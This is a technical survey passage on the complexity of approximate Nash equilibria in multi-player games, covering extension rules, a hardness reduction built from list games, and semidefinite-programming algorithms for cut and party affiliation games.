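Briest, Goldberg and Röglin (2008), in *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players*, extended the two-player algorithm that guarantees 1/2 to k players, with a guaranteed error of 1 − 1/k. Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha independently obtained very similar results in the same year. For three players, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Player 1 puts probability 2/3 on an arbitrary action, and player 2 puts probability 1/2 on an arbitrary action.
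2. Player 3 plays a best response to these two actions.
3. Player 2 puts her remaining 1/2 on a best response to player 1's arbitrary action and player 3's strategy.
4. Player 1 puts her remaining 1/3 on a best response to the strategies of the other two.

Player 1 plays a best response with probability 1/3, so her regret is at most 2/3. Player 2 plays her arbitrary action half the time. Otherwise she plays an action that is a best response unless player 1 departs from her own arbitrary action, which happens with probability 1/3. Player 2's regret is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 2/3. Player 3 plays a best response to a pair of actions that the other two players play together with probability 1/3, so her regret is also at most 2/3.

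No player uses more than two actions, and Briest and colleagues proved that no fixed number of actions per player can guarantee a regret below 1 − 1/k. The proof uses random games, as the two-player proof does. Suppose three players have 10,000 actions each. For each combination of actions, a random draw decides which player earns 1, and the others earn 0. If two players use two actions each, we expect about 123 of the third player's actions to win against all four combinations. So almost certainly, every player has an action that earns 1 whichever two actions each of the others uses. But the payoffs add up to 1, so someone earns at most 1/3 and has a regret of at least 2/3.

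Algorithms that use more actions can do better, and they can be extended to more players. An algorithm that guarantees an error of α for r players yields one that guarantees 1/(2 − α) for r + 1 players. The added player first picks an arbitrary action, and the original algorithm runs on the game that remains for the others. The added player then plays her arbitrary action with probability θ and a best response to the others' strategies with probability 1 − θ. Her regret is at most θ. The others' regret is at most α when she plays the arbitrary action and at most 1 otherwise, so it is at most θα + 1 − θ overall. Setting the two bounds equal gives θ = 1/(2 − α), which is the guaranteed error.

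If α′ is the new guarantee, then

1/(1 − α′) = 1/(1 − α) + 1.

A single player can choose her best action, so we can start from α = 0 with one player. After k − 1 extensions, the rule gives 1 − 1/k, the same guaranteed error as the algorithm above.

### Three players without the extension rule

For two players, the best algorithms rely on linear programming. Briest and colleagues noted that this approach does not work with more players. If we solve for two players' strategies at once, a third player's payoff depends on products of their probabilities, so the constraints are no longer linear. Until 2025, the best guarantee for three players was 0.6, which the extension rule gives starting from 1/3.

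Li, Li and Deng (2025) lowered this to 1/2 + δ for every δ > 0 in *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They gave a language model the building blocks of LegoNE, the framework that automatically computes an algorithm's worst-case error, and had it revise its proposals based on the computed errors. The model produced the new algorithm in the eleventh of twelve rounds. This algorithm descends to a stationary point of the three-player game, constructs further strategies from there, and mixes them in proportions that minimise the largest regret. The model proposed seven different algorithms over the twelve rounds, and only the first used the extension rule.

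The extension rule would reach 1/2 for three players only if it could start from exact equilibria of two-player games. The new algorithm therefore does as well as the old method could have done with a perfect two-player algorithm. We can now apply the rule from three players upwards. The table leaves out arbitrarily small additions to the errors:

| Players | Two actions per player | Extension from 0.309 for two players | Extension from 1/2 for three players |
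|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.591 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The last column is 1 − 1/(k − 1), which tends to 1. A better starting point cannot change this limit, because each new player adds 1 to 1/(1 − α), whatever the value of α. So for large k, the guarantees are hardly better than the trivial error of 1.

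Deligkas, Fearnley, Savani and Spirakis gave an algorithm for polymatrix games that guarantees an error of 1/2 + δ for any number of players. They pointed out that in general games, nobody knew of any error below 1 that algorithms could guarantee for every fixed number of players. The question is whether a single ε, such as 0.99, works for all of them, even if the running time is a different polynomial for each number of players.

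### A game made of lists

In October 2026 Deng and colleagues answered no, assuming PPAD-ETH. Their proof reduces the problem of finding a δ-NE in a k-player game G to that of finding an ε-NE in a game H with C players, for any fixed k and any constants δ and ε between 0 and 1. Any ε-NE of H yields a δ-NE of G, even when δ is 0.001 and ε is 0.99. C depends on k, δ and ε but not on how many actions the players of G have. OpenAI's models GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol helped to find and simplify the proof.

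Suppose G has two players. In H, each player chooses a list of t pairs, where a pair consists of a row and a column of G. All players choose their lists at the same time, and the following calculation then determines their payoffs:

1. Every player's list starts with weight 1.
2. In round s, take the s-th pair from every list. The rows of these pairs, in proportion to the weights of their lists, form a mixed strategy x for the row player of G. The columns form a strategy y for the column player.
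3. The score of a pair is the average of what its row would earn against y and what its column would earn against x.
4. A filter reduces the weights of low-scoring lists until the total weight is a fixed fraction q of what it was before the round. Lists that score far enough above the filter's cutoff keep their full weight.
5. After t rounds, a player earns 1 if her list has never lost any weight, and 0 otherwise.

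The total weight starts at C and ends at q^t · C. Each player who earns 1 still has weight 1, so at most a fraction q^t of the players can earn anything. With q = 0.95 and t = 104, this fraction is less than 0.5%, whatever the players do.

Suppose G is matching pennies, where the row player wins if the coins match, and H has 1,000 players who all list (heads, heads) in every round. Then x and y are both "heads", and the pair scores 1/2 because the row player wins and the column player loses. All lists score the same, so they all lose weight in the first round and everyone earns 0. If one player instead lists (heads, tails) in every round, both halves of her pair are best responses. The filter then takes the whole reduction in weight from the other lists, and she earns 1. Any player could make this change, so each has a regret of 1.

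### Recovering an equilibrium of the original game

To turn an ε-NE of H into a δ-NE of G, Deng and colleagues average the players' mixed strategies into one distribution over lists and run the same rounds on it. Before each reduction, they check whether at least a fraction 1 − β of the weight lies on pairs that score within Δ of the maximum possible score. If it does, x and y form an approximate equilibrium of G. In each of these pairs, the row and the column are both within 2Δ of a best response. The remaining pairs have total weight at most β, so they add at most β to a player's regret, and each player's regret is at most β + 2Δ. For δ = 0.2, we can choose β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.04, which bounds each regret by 0.18.

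In the example, the check fails because all the weight is on a pair that scores 1/2, while the best pair scores 1. If the players chose each of the four pairs with equal probability, x and y would each play both actions with probability 1/2, and every pair would score 1/2. The check would then succeed in the first round and return the exact equilibrium of matching pennies.

Now suppose the check fails in every round. Then more than 10 per cent of the weight is always on pairs that score more than 0.04 below the best pair. The filter removes only 5 per cent of the weight, since q is set to 1 − β/2. It removes everything below a cutoff and tapers off over a band of width 0.01 above it. If the best pair lost any weight, the cutoff would be less than 0.01 below its score, and the filter would remove all of the low-scoring pairs, which hold more than 10 per cent of the weight. The best pair therefore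 keeps its full weight, and so does a list that contains the best pair of every round.

This argument uses the averaged distribution, but payoffs in H depend on the lists the players actually draw. With many players, the drawn lists resemble the average. Deng and colleagues show that errors in the scores and weights grow from round to round but remain proportional to 1/√C. A player who deviates to the list of best pairs therefore earns 1 with probability at least 1 − K/√C, where K depends on k, β, Δ and t.

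After a failed recovery, every player thus has a deviation worth nearly 1, although the average payoff is at most q^t. The average regret is at least

1 − q^t − K/√C.

For ε = 0.99, choosing t = 104 makes q^t less than 0.005, and a large enough C makes K/√C less than 0.005 too. If the check failed in every round, the average regret would be above 0.99, which is impossible in a 0.99-NE. So the check must succeed in some round.

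K must not depend on the number of actions N. Each player of H has N^(2t) possible lists, so the game has N^(2tC) pure profiles, which is polynomial in N only if t and C are constants. An argument that needed accurate scores for all pairs at once would require C to grow with log N. Writing down H would then take quasi-polynomial time, and the small-support search could already solve G in that time. Deng and colleagues avoid this by controlling only the average error over the lists the players draw and the error for the deviating player's own pairs.

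The proof uses only the average regret, so it also covers weak approximate equilibria. If nine tenths of the players may have any regret and the rest have regret at most 0.5, the average is at most 0.95, and suitable values of t and C still guarantee recovery. The game is symmetric and all payoffs in H are 0 or 1, so restricting the problem to symmetric games or to 0/1 payoffs does not make it easier.

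### What the assumption adds

The reduction needs no unproven assumption. If some single ε below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players, then so is every positive ε, because we can turn any game into a suitable H and solve H instead. Otherwise, no ε below 1 is achievable for all numbers of players. For example, a guarantee of 1/2 for all numbers of players would imply a guarantee of 1/4.

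PPAD-ETH is needed only to exclude the first possibility. Under this assumption, Rubinstein proved that there is a constant error that polynomial-time algorithms cannot achieve for two players, and the reduction extends this to every ε below 1 for some larger number of players. The resulting lower bound is quasi-polynomial and nearly matches the running time of the small-support search. Any other proof that polynomial-time algorithms cannot achieve some fixed error for some fixed number of players would work equally well.

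### How many players the hard games need

For each number of players k, let ε_k be the threshold above which polynomial-time algorithms can find an ε-NE. Adding a player who doesn't affect the others turns a k-player game into an equivalent (k + 1)-player game, so ε_k never decreases as k grows. Under PPAD-ETH, ε_k tends to 1, but the theorem that shows this does not give its value for any particular k.

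The existing algorithms set a minimum number of players for a hard game. At ε = 0.99, a hard game must have more than 100 players, since the algorithm of Briest and colleagues handles 100. For any ε above 1/2, it must have at least four, since the algorithm of Li and colleagues handles three.

The number that the reduction uses is far larger. Deng and colleagues bound it by

exp(O((1 + log(1/(1 − ε)))²)),

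where the hidden constant depends on k and δ. This grows faster than any power of 1/(1 − ε), while the minimum from the algorithms is only 1/(1 − ε). Deng and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial or even a linear number would be enough. The constants are also enormous. In the example with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.99, the explicit formulas in the proof require more than 10⁷⁰⁰ players. Rubinstein's δ is much smaller than 0.2, which raises the number further. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a 0.9-NE is hard to find in games with, say, 20 players.

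In November 2026, Tang and colleagues improved the guarantee for very large k. Their algorithm guarantees an error of 1 − σ/k for any fixed σ below about 1.5867, once k is large enough. The extension rule gives only 1 − 1/(k − c) for some constant c, however good its starting point is.

It uses the same kind of descent as the two-player algorithms. When no small change of strategies lowers the largest regret enough, the dual solution of the linear program gives a weight to each player and a nearly best response for each player with positive weight. The algorithm then makes a repair by mixing these responses into the current strategies, giving less weight to players who received more in earlier repairs. A repair may not lower the largest regret immediately. Tang and colleagues prove that the process ends by showing that every step after the first repair raises a quantity that combines the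 current regret with the weight remaining from past repairs.

The proof requires more than seven billion players, so the result matters mainly for what it shows about how fast ε_k approaches 1 as k grows. For very large k, 1 − ε_k is at least about 1.58/k. Under PPAD-ETH, Deng and colleagues' bound implies that 1 − ε_k is at most about e^(−c√(log k)) for some constant c > 0, which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of 1/k.

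### Graphical games with many actions

Deligkas and colleagues conjectured that their threshold of 1/2 for graphical games with two actions per player also holds for more actions. Choosing uniformly among m actions guarantees only a (1 − 1/m)-NE, but the algorithm for polymatrix games gave some reason to think 1/2 was achievable. They named finding a polynomial-time algorithm for a 1/2-NE of any graphical game as the main open problem.

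The theorem of Deng and colleagues rules out such an algorithm under PPAD-ETH. Any game with C players is also a graphical game with the same payoff tables, in which each player's neighbours are the other C − 1 players. Because C is a constant, the number of neighbours is bounded, and finding an ε-NE in these games is hard for every ε below 1. So if the number of actions is unlimited, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below the trivial 1.

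This refutation needs a stronger assumption than the two-action result, which requires only that PPAD is hard. It also needs the number of actions to grow, because games with C players and three actions each have only finitely many combinations of actions and so cannot be the hard games. The conjecture could still be true for graphical games with exactly three actions per player. For those games, hardness for errors below 1/2 carries over from the two-action case, and uniform mixing guarantees an error of at most 2/3.

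### Why two players are unaffected

The reduction increases the permitted error by adding players, so it gives no new result for two-player games. A similar amplification for two-player games could raise the error to at most 0.309, rather than to 1, because polynomial-time algorithms already find equilibria with larger errors. The proof by Deng and colleagues also requires that a single player's list have little effect on the scores, but with two players it makes up half of the initial weight.

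## Since 2022: semidefinite programming for cut games and the missing lower bound

The guaranteed factor for cut games was 3 from 2010 until 2022, when Caragiannis and Jiang lowered it to (1 + 2√13)/3, or about 2.7371, plus any ε > 0. Their algorithm keeps the block-by-block scheme, so the guarantee is still slightly more than the stretch. The stretch is the largest factor by which a group of light players could raise its share of the potential by switching together.

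If light players only move one at a time, the stretch can stay at 3. In the path a, x, y, b, neither x nor y gains by switching sides alone, but if both switch, the number of cut edges rises from one to three. Caragiannis and Jiang therefore also let light players switch in groups, and the new part of their algorithm finds these groups.

### Searching for a group

Suppose a group R of light players switches sides. Let P be the total weight of the cut edges that touch R before the switch, and P′ the corresponding weight afterwards. The algorithm has to find out whether some group has P′ > σP, where σ is slightly above the target factor. Each edge adds its weight, multiplied by a number from this table, to P′ − σP:

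| Edge | Neither endpoint in R | One endpoint in R | Both endpoints in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| not in the cut | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| in the cut | 0 | −σ | 1 − σ |

We can write these entries with two 0-or-1 terms. XOR is 1 if exactly one endpoint is in R, and OR is 1 if at least one is. An edge outside the cut contributes XOR, and an edge in the cut contributes −[(σ − 1)·OR + XOR]. For the group of x and y in the path, the two outer edges contribute 1 each and the middle edge contributes −(σ − 1), so the total is 3 − σ. This is positive for σ = 2.74, so the search would find the group.

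Finding the best group is NP-hard in general. If no edge is in the cut yet, for example, it amounts to finding a maximum cut. Caragiannis and Jiang therefore use a semidefinite program, which replaces each player's yes-or-no decision with a unit vector in a space of many dimensions. A special vector v̂ stands for "in R" and its opposite −v̂ for "not in R". Players outside the light block have the vector −v̂, while the program can point the others in any direction. It replaces the two terms for an edge between players j and k with

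XOR = (1 − vⱼ·vₖ)/2 and OR = (3 + v̂·vⱼ + v̂·vₖ − vⱼ·vₖ)/4.

If every vector is v̂ or −v̂, these formulas give the original values. A further constraint excludes the solution in which nobody is in R. A computer can solve the program to high precision in polynomial time. If the optimum is zero or less, no group can multiply its share by more than σ, and the light players are ready for the next phase. If the optimum is positive, the algorithm has to turn the vectors back into a group.

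### Rotating the vectors before rounding

The usual way to do this comes from Goemans and Williamson, who used semidefinite programming to find heavy cuts. They choose a random hyperplane through the origin and separate the players by which side their vectors lie on. *Triangles Improve 0.878 Approximation for Maxcut* (George, Louis and Paul, 2025) gives the method's guarantee as 0.87856 of the maximum cut. In the search for a group, R would be the players on the same side of the hyperplane as v̂.

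When R switches, an edge enters or leaves the cut only if exactly one of its endpoints is in R. The hyperplane should therefore often separate the endpoints of edges outside the cut and rarely separate those of edges in the cut. Without a further step, it separates the endpoints of edges in the cut far too often. For example, an edge in the cut may have endpoints whose vectors are 10° and 3.94° from −v̂, in the same direction, so that they are 6.06° apart. Both players should almost certainly stay, and the program's penalty is only 1.28 per cent of the edge's weight. But a random hyperplane separates the two vectors with probability 6.06/180, or 3.4 per cent.

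Caragiannis and Jiang first rotate each vector towards v̂ or −v̂, whichever is nearer. A vector at an angle θ from v̂ moves, within the plane that contains both, to the angle

f(θ) = 90° · (1 − cos θ).

The vectors in the example start at 170° and 176.06° from v̂ and move to about 178.6° and 179.8°. The probability of separating them falls to 0.641 per cent, just under half the value the program assigns to the pair.

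The rotation also makes it less likely that the hyperplane separates the endpoints of edges outside the cut. If two such players have vectors 10° from v̂ on opposite sides, XOR is 3.02 per cent, but after the rotation the hyperplane separates them with probability 1.52 per cent. This is still slightly more than half of XOR. The proof shows that the same holds for every pair of vectors:

- for an edge outside the cut, the probability of separation is at least ½ · XOR;
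- for an edge in the cut, it is at most ½ · [(ρ − 1)·OR + XOR], where ρ is (1 + 2√13)/3.

The weight of the cut therefore increases in expectation by at least half the program's objective value, plus a small amount because σ is slightly larger than ρ. The algorithm rounds the vectors many times and keeps the best group.

### Where the constant comes from

The inequality for edges in the cut determines ρ. It is tightest when both vectors are close to −v̂. Suppose they form small angles s and t with −v̂, in radians, in the same direction and with s > t. The probability of separation after the rotation is then about (s² − t²)/4, and the bound is about

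[(ρ − 1)(s² + t²) + (ρ + 1)(s − t)²]/16.

The bound is large enough if

(2ρ − 4)s² − 2(ρ + 1)st + (2ρ + 4)t² ≥ 0.

For this to hold for every ratio of s to t, (ρ + 1)² must be at most (2ρ − 4)(2ρ + 4), which simplifies to 3ρ² − 2ρ − 17 ≥ 0. The smallest positive ρ that satisfies this is (1 + 2√13)/3. At this value the critical ratio of s to t is about 2.54, as in the example with 10° and 3.94°.

Caragiannis and Jiang fully prove the inequality for edges outside the cut. For edges in the cut, they prove it when v̂ and the two players' vectors lie in one plane, which includes the critical case. They check all other positions by extensive numerical computation, so the guarantee of 2.7371 depends partly on numerical evidence.

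The algorithm is randomized and succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/n for n players. It runs in polynomial time, but for 100 players and ε = 0.1, the proof allows about 4 · 10¹⁵ group moves. A group move raises the weight of the cut but can lower the utility of some players in the group. The algorithm therefore does not show that a short sequence of individual improving moves leads to a 2.7371-approximate equilibrium. For such sequences, the guarantee is still 3 + ε.

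With minor changes, the algorithm also works for party affiliation games. Whether two players are friends or enemies, their edge changes between satisfied and unsatisfied when exactly one of them switches, so satisfied edges can replace cut edges. Bhalgat and colleagues had observed that the approximation factor in these games is the same whether players collect payoffs or pay costs, so the new guarantee covers both versions.

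### The range between 1 and 2.7371

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have improved on 2.7371 for cut or party affiliation games, or on the factors that Caragiannis and colleagues obtained for other flip games. Some later work on cut games has studied other questions; for example, *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (2026) shows that when the cut has three or more parts, a coalition may want to deviate from a maximum cut.

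No one appears to have proved PLS-hardness for any constant factor above 1 in any of these games either. A polynomial-time algorithm may exist for every factor above 1, or there may be a threshold anywhere up to 2.7371.

### Gates that work at a constant factor

A hardness proof for a constant factor would need gates in which a player who chooses wrongly can raise her payoff by a constant factor by switching. The NOR gate from the proof for exact equilibria already has this property. Its player has three edges of weight w, two to inputs and one to a fixed node, and lighter output edges to later gates. She gets at least 2w on the correct side and at most w plus the total weight of her output edges on the wrong side. If the output edges weigh 0.3w in total, switching to the correct side multiplies her payoff by at least 2/1.3, or about 1.54. A 1.5-approximate equilibrium therefore evaluates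 the circuit correctly, provided the weights fall quickly enough from gate to gate.

This works for every factor below 2. It fails at a factor of 2 because, when the inputs differ, the player gets only 2w on the correct side and w on the other, even if the gate has no outputs. Changing the weights of the three edges does not help. A proof that uses one player per gate therefore cannot cover factors between 2 and 2.7371.

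Returning the result to the circuit's input is much harder. Suppose a neighbour's position must determine a player's side in every ρ-approximate equilibrium. When the neighbour moves, the player's utility on a given side must change from at least ρ/(ρ + 1) of her total edge weight to at most 1/(ρ + 1). The edge between them must therefore carry at least a fraction (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1) of the total, which limits how many neighbours can have this kind of influence:

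| Factor ρ | Smallest share of the player's total weight | Most neighbours with this influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 201 |
| 1.1 | 4.8% | 21 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 3 |
| 2.7371 | 46.5% | 2 |

This is why the binary counter of Bhalgat and colleagues needs a factor that approaches 1 as the counter grows. The counter also uses extremely light edges, which can still trigger a move if the player's other edges are chosen to leave her just short of moving. For example, suppose fixed neighbours give a player 100 on the left and 199 on the right, and an edge of weight 2 connects her to a signal node. When both are on the left, she can raise her utility from 100 to 201 by switching sides, which is a 2-move. If she is on the left and the signal node is on the right, she has 102 and would get only 199 by switching, so she has no 2-move.

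This is enough to make a sequence of moves long, because we can choose the starting state, but not enough for a hardness proof. If the player is already on the right, she has no reason to leave, whatever the signal. An approximate equilibrium may have her there from the start, so we cannot infer the signal node's position from hers.

### Why heavy players cannot move often

At ρ = 1.5, a player whose heavy edges cancel can pass a signal from one edge to edges almost twice as heavy, so a chain of somewhat more than 100 players could amplify the signal by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. But the standard proof requires a signal to return to the heaviest part of the graph after every improvement of the Flip solution, and this is impossible at a constant factor.

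A ρ-move raises the weight of the cut by more than (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1) times the moving player's total weight, and other players' improving moves never lower it. If a game has 1,000 players and the heaviest has total weight T, the cut weighs at most 500T. At ρ = 1.5, each 1.5-move by a player with total weight at least T/1000 adds more than T/5000, so these players can make at most 2.5 million such moves in total. In general, the bound is polynomial in the number of players.

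Some instances of Flip need exponentially many improvements, so a reduction that copies every improved solution back to the heaviest players would need those players to move exponentially many times. They can do this in the proof for exact equilibria because their heavy edges cancel and each move gains very little. The problem does not arise in general congestion games, for which *Inapproximability of Pure Nash Equilibria* proves hardness at every factor. In these games, a player who could use very high-cost resources may currently have almost no cost, so her moves may barely change the potential.

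A proof for cut games could instead use a game that imitates a counter, in which the heaviest players move rarely and the lightest ones move exponentially often. It could also use a game whose equilibria encode solutions to a search problem, even if the improving moves don't simulate the search. Caragiannis and Jiang suggest strengthening the hardness results for graphs of bounded degree. If a player has at most five neighbours, at least one of her edges carries at least a fifth of her total weight, which is the share a decisive edge needs at ρ = 1.5. But in the known hard instances of degree five, heavy edges cancel in pairs, and the decisive edge may have a far smaller share.

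### A PCP theorem for local search

The PCP theorem creates a gap by turning any constraint problem into one in which either some assignment satisfies all the constraints or every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of them. A similar theorem for PLS might turn any cut game into another whose ρ-approximate equilibria each yield an exact equilibrium of the original. It is unclear what quantity would replace the fraction of violated constraints in such a theorem.

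The weight of the cut is unsuitable because Orlin et al.'s approximation scheme rules out a gap there. According to *On the Complexity of Local Search for Weighted Standard Set Problems* (2010), the scheme applies to every linear combinatorial optimisation problem in PLS.

The proportion of dissatisfied players, which corresponds most closely to the fraction of violated constraints, does not work either. For any constant ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a state in which at least nine tenths of the players are within a factor of about 1 + ε of their better choice:

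1. Divide the players into blocks by total weight, so that the upper limit of each block is Δ times that of the next, where Δ is a large polynomial in n and 1/ε.
2. Select every tenth block. There are ten ways to do this, and at least one selects no more than a tenth of the players. Place these players arbitrarily and freeze them.
3. The other players now form groups of at most nine consecutive blocks. Starting with the heaviest group, let the players in each group make (1 + ε)-moves until none remain.

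Total weights within a group differ by a factor of at most Δ⁹, which is polynomial, so each group finishes in polynomial time. A frozen block separates consecutive groups, so players who move later are lighter by a factor of at least Δ and barely affect those who have finished. The method works for any constant fraction in place of nine tenths, although the exponent in the running time grows.

For mixed equilibria, the PCP theorem for PPAD implies that even weak approximate equilibria are hard to find in polymatrix games. Nothing similar can hold for cut games unless every problem in PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm. The amplification method of Deng and colleagues does not carry over directly because it relies on the average regret of all players. A gap theorem for cut games would have to ensure that at least one player, possibly a very light one, can improve by a constant factor whenever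 the state does not yield an exact equilibrium of the original game.

The algorithm also limits which games can be hard. If every tenth block is empty, the algorithm doesn't have to freeze any players and finds a nearly exact equilibrium for all of them. The weights in a hard family of games must therefore cover an exponentially large range without wide gaps at regular intervals, so any signal has to pass through players of every size.

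### The case for arbitrarily good approximation

The loss in Caragiannis and Jiang's algorithm comes entirely from the search for groups. With an exact search, the same scheme would reach every factor above 1. If the semidefinite program has a positive optimum, rounding finds a group whose switch makes the cut heavier. Otherwise, the only guarantee is that no group can multiply its share by more than σ. Caragiannis and Jiang expect that other rotation functions or more elaborate rounding methods might give better factors.

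The known hard instances are also fragile, since adding random noise to the weights makes improving moves converge quickly in many cut games. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* extends this to party affiliation games and shows that the expected number of steps is of order 2^d·n·m²·φ, where d is the maximum degree, m the number of edges and φ the density of the noise. As in cut games, this result does not in general give approximate equilibria of the original game without noise.

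A weaker guarantee is also possible without losing a constant factor. In an exact equilibrium, every player earns at least half the total weight of her edges. *Local Guarantees in Graph Cuts and Clustering* (2017) gives an algorithm that ensures every player at least 1/(2 + ε) of the smallest such total. The algorithm lowers edge weights, keeping every player's total at or above this minimum, until every remaining edge touches a player whose total equals it. The remaining edges together then weigh at most n times the minimum, so local search is fast. However, the resulting state can be far from an approximate equilibrium, because a player whose total is 1,000 may earn only about 0.5 if another player's total is 1.

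In *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games*, Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues (2019) studied cut games in which each node has a weight and each edge's weight is the product of its endpoints' weights. Finding an exact equilibrium is still PLS-complete, but they showed how to find a (1 + ε)-approximate one in polynomial time when the number of different node weights is constant. They suggest that approximation may be easier in these games than in general cut games. However, requiring a constant number of weights is a strong restriction, because the cuts of a graph with m edges and D different edge weights have at most (m + 1)^D different weights, so for constant D even simple local search finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

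### The case for a constant barrier

Better rounding cannot bring the present method's stretch arbitrarily close to 1, because if the stretch for all players together is at most σ, the maximum cut weighs at most σ times the current one. The unique games conjecture, a common assumption about the hardness of certain constraint problems, implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 0.87856 of the maximum cut, so σ must be at least 1/0.87856, or about 1.14. Even without the conjecture, guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the maximum is NP-hard, so σ must be at least 17/16, or about 1.06, unless P = NP.

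These limits do not apply to the equilibrium problem. In unweighted graphs, finding a maximum cut is NP-hard, but local search finds an exact equilibrium in no more moves than the graph has edges. *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi, 2025) shows that finding two different local optima is NP-hard for unweighted cuts, but one is enough for an equilibrium. An algorithm that gets below 1.14 would probably have to find equilibria without first ruling out profitable moves by large groups.

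The gates are the best reason to think a barrier might exist. They compute reliably at any factor below 2, so a hardness proof would only have to rebuild the feedback to the circuit's input. For factors between 2 and 2.7371, a proof would lack even the gates, so a better algorithm seems more likely there than a hardness proof.
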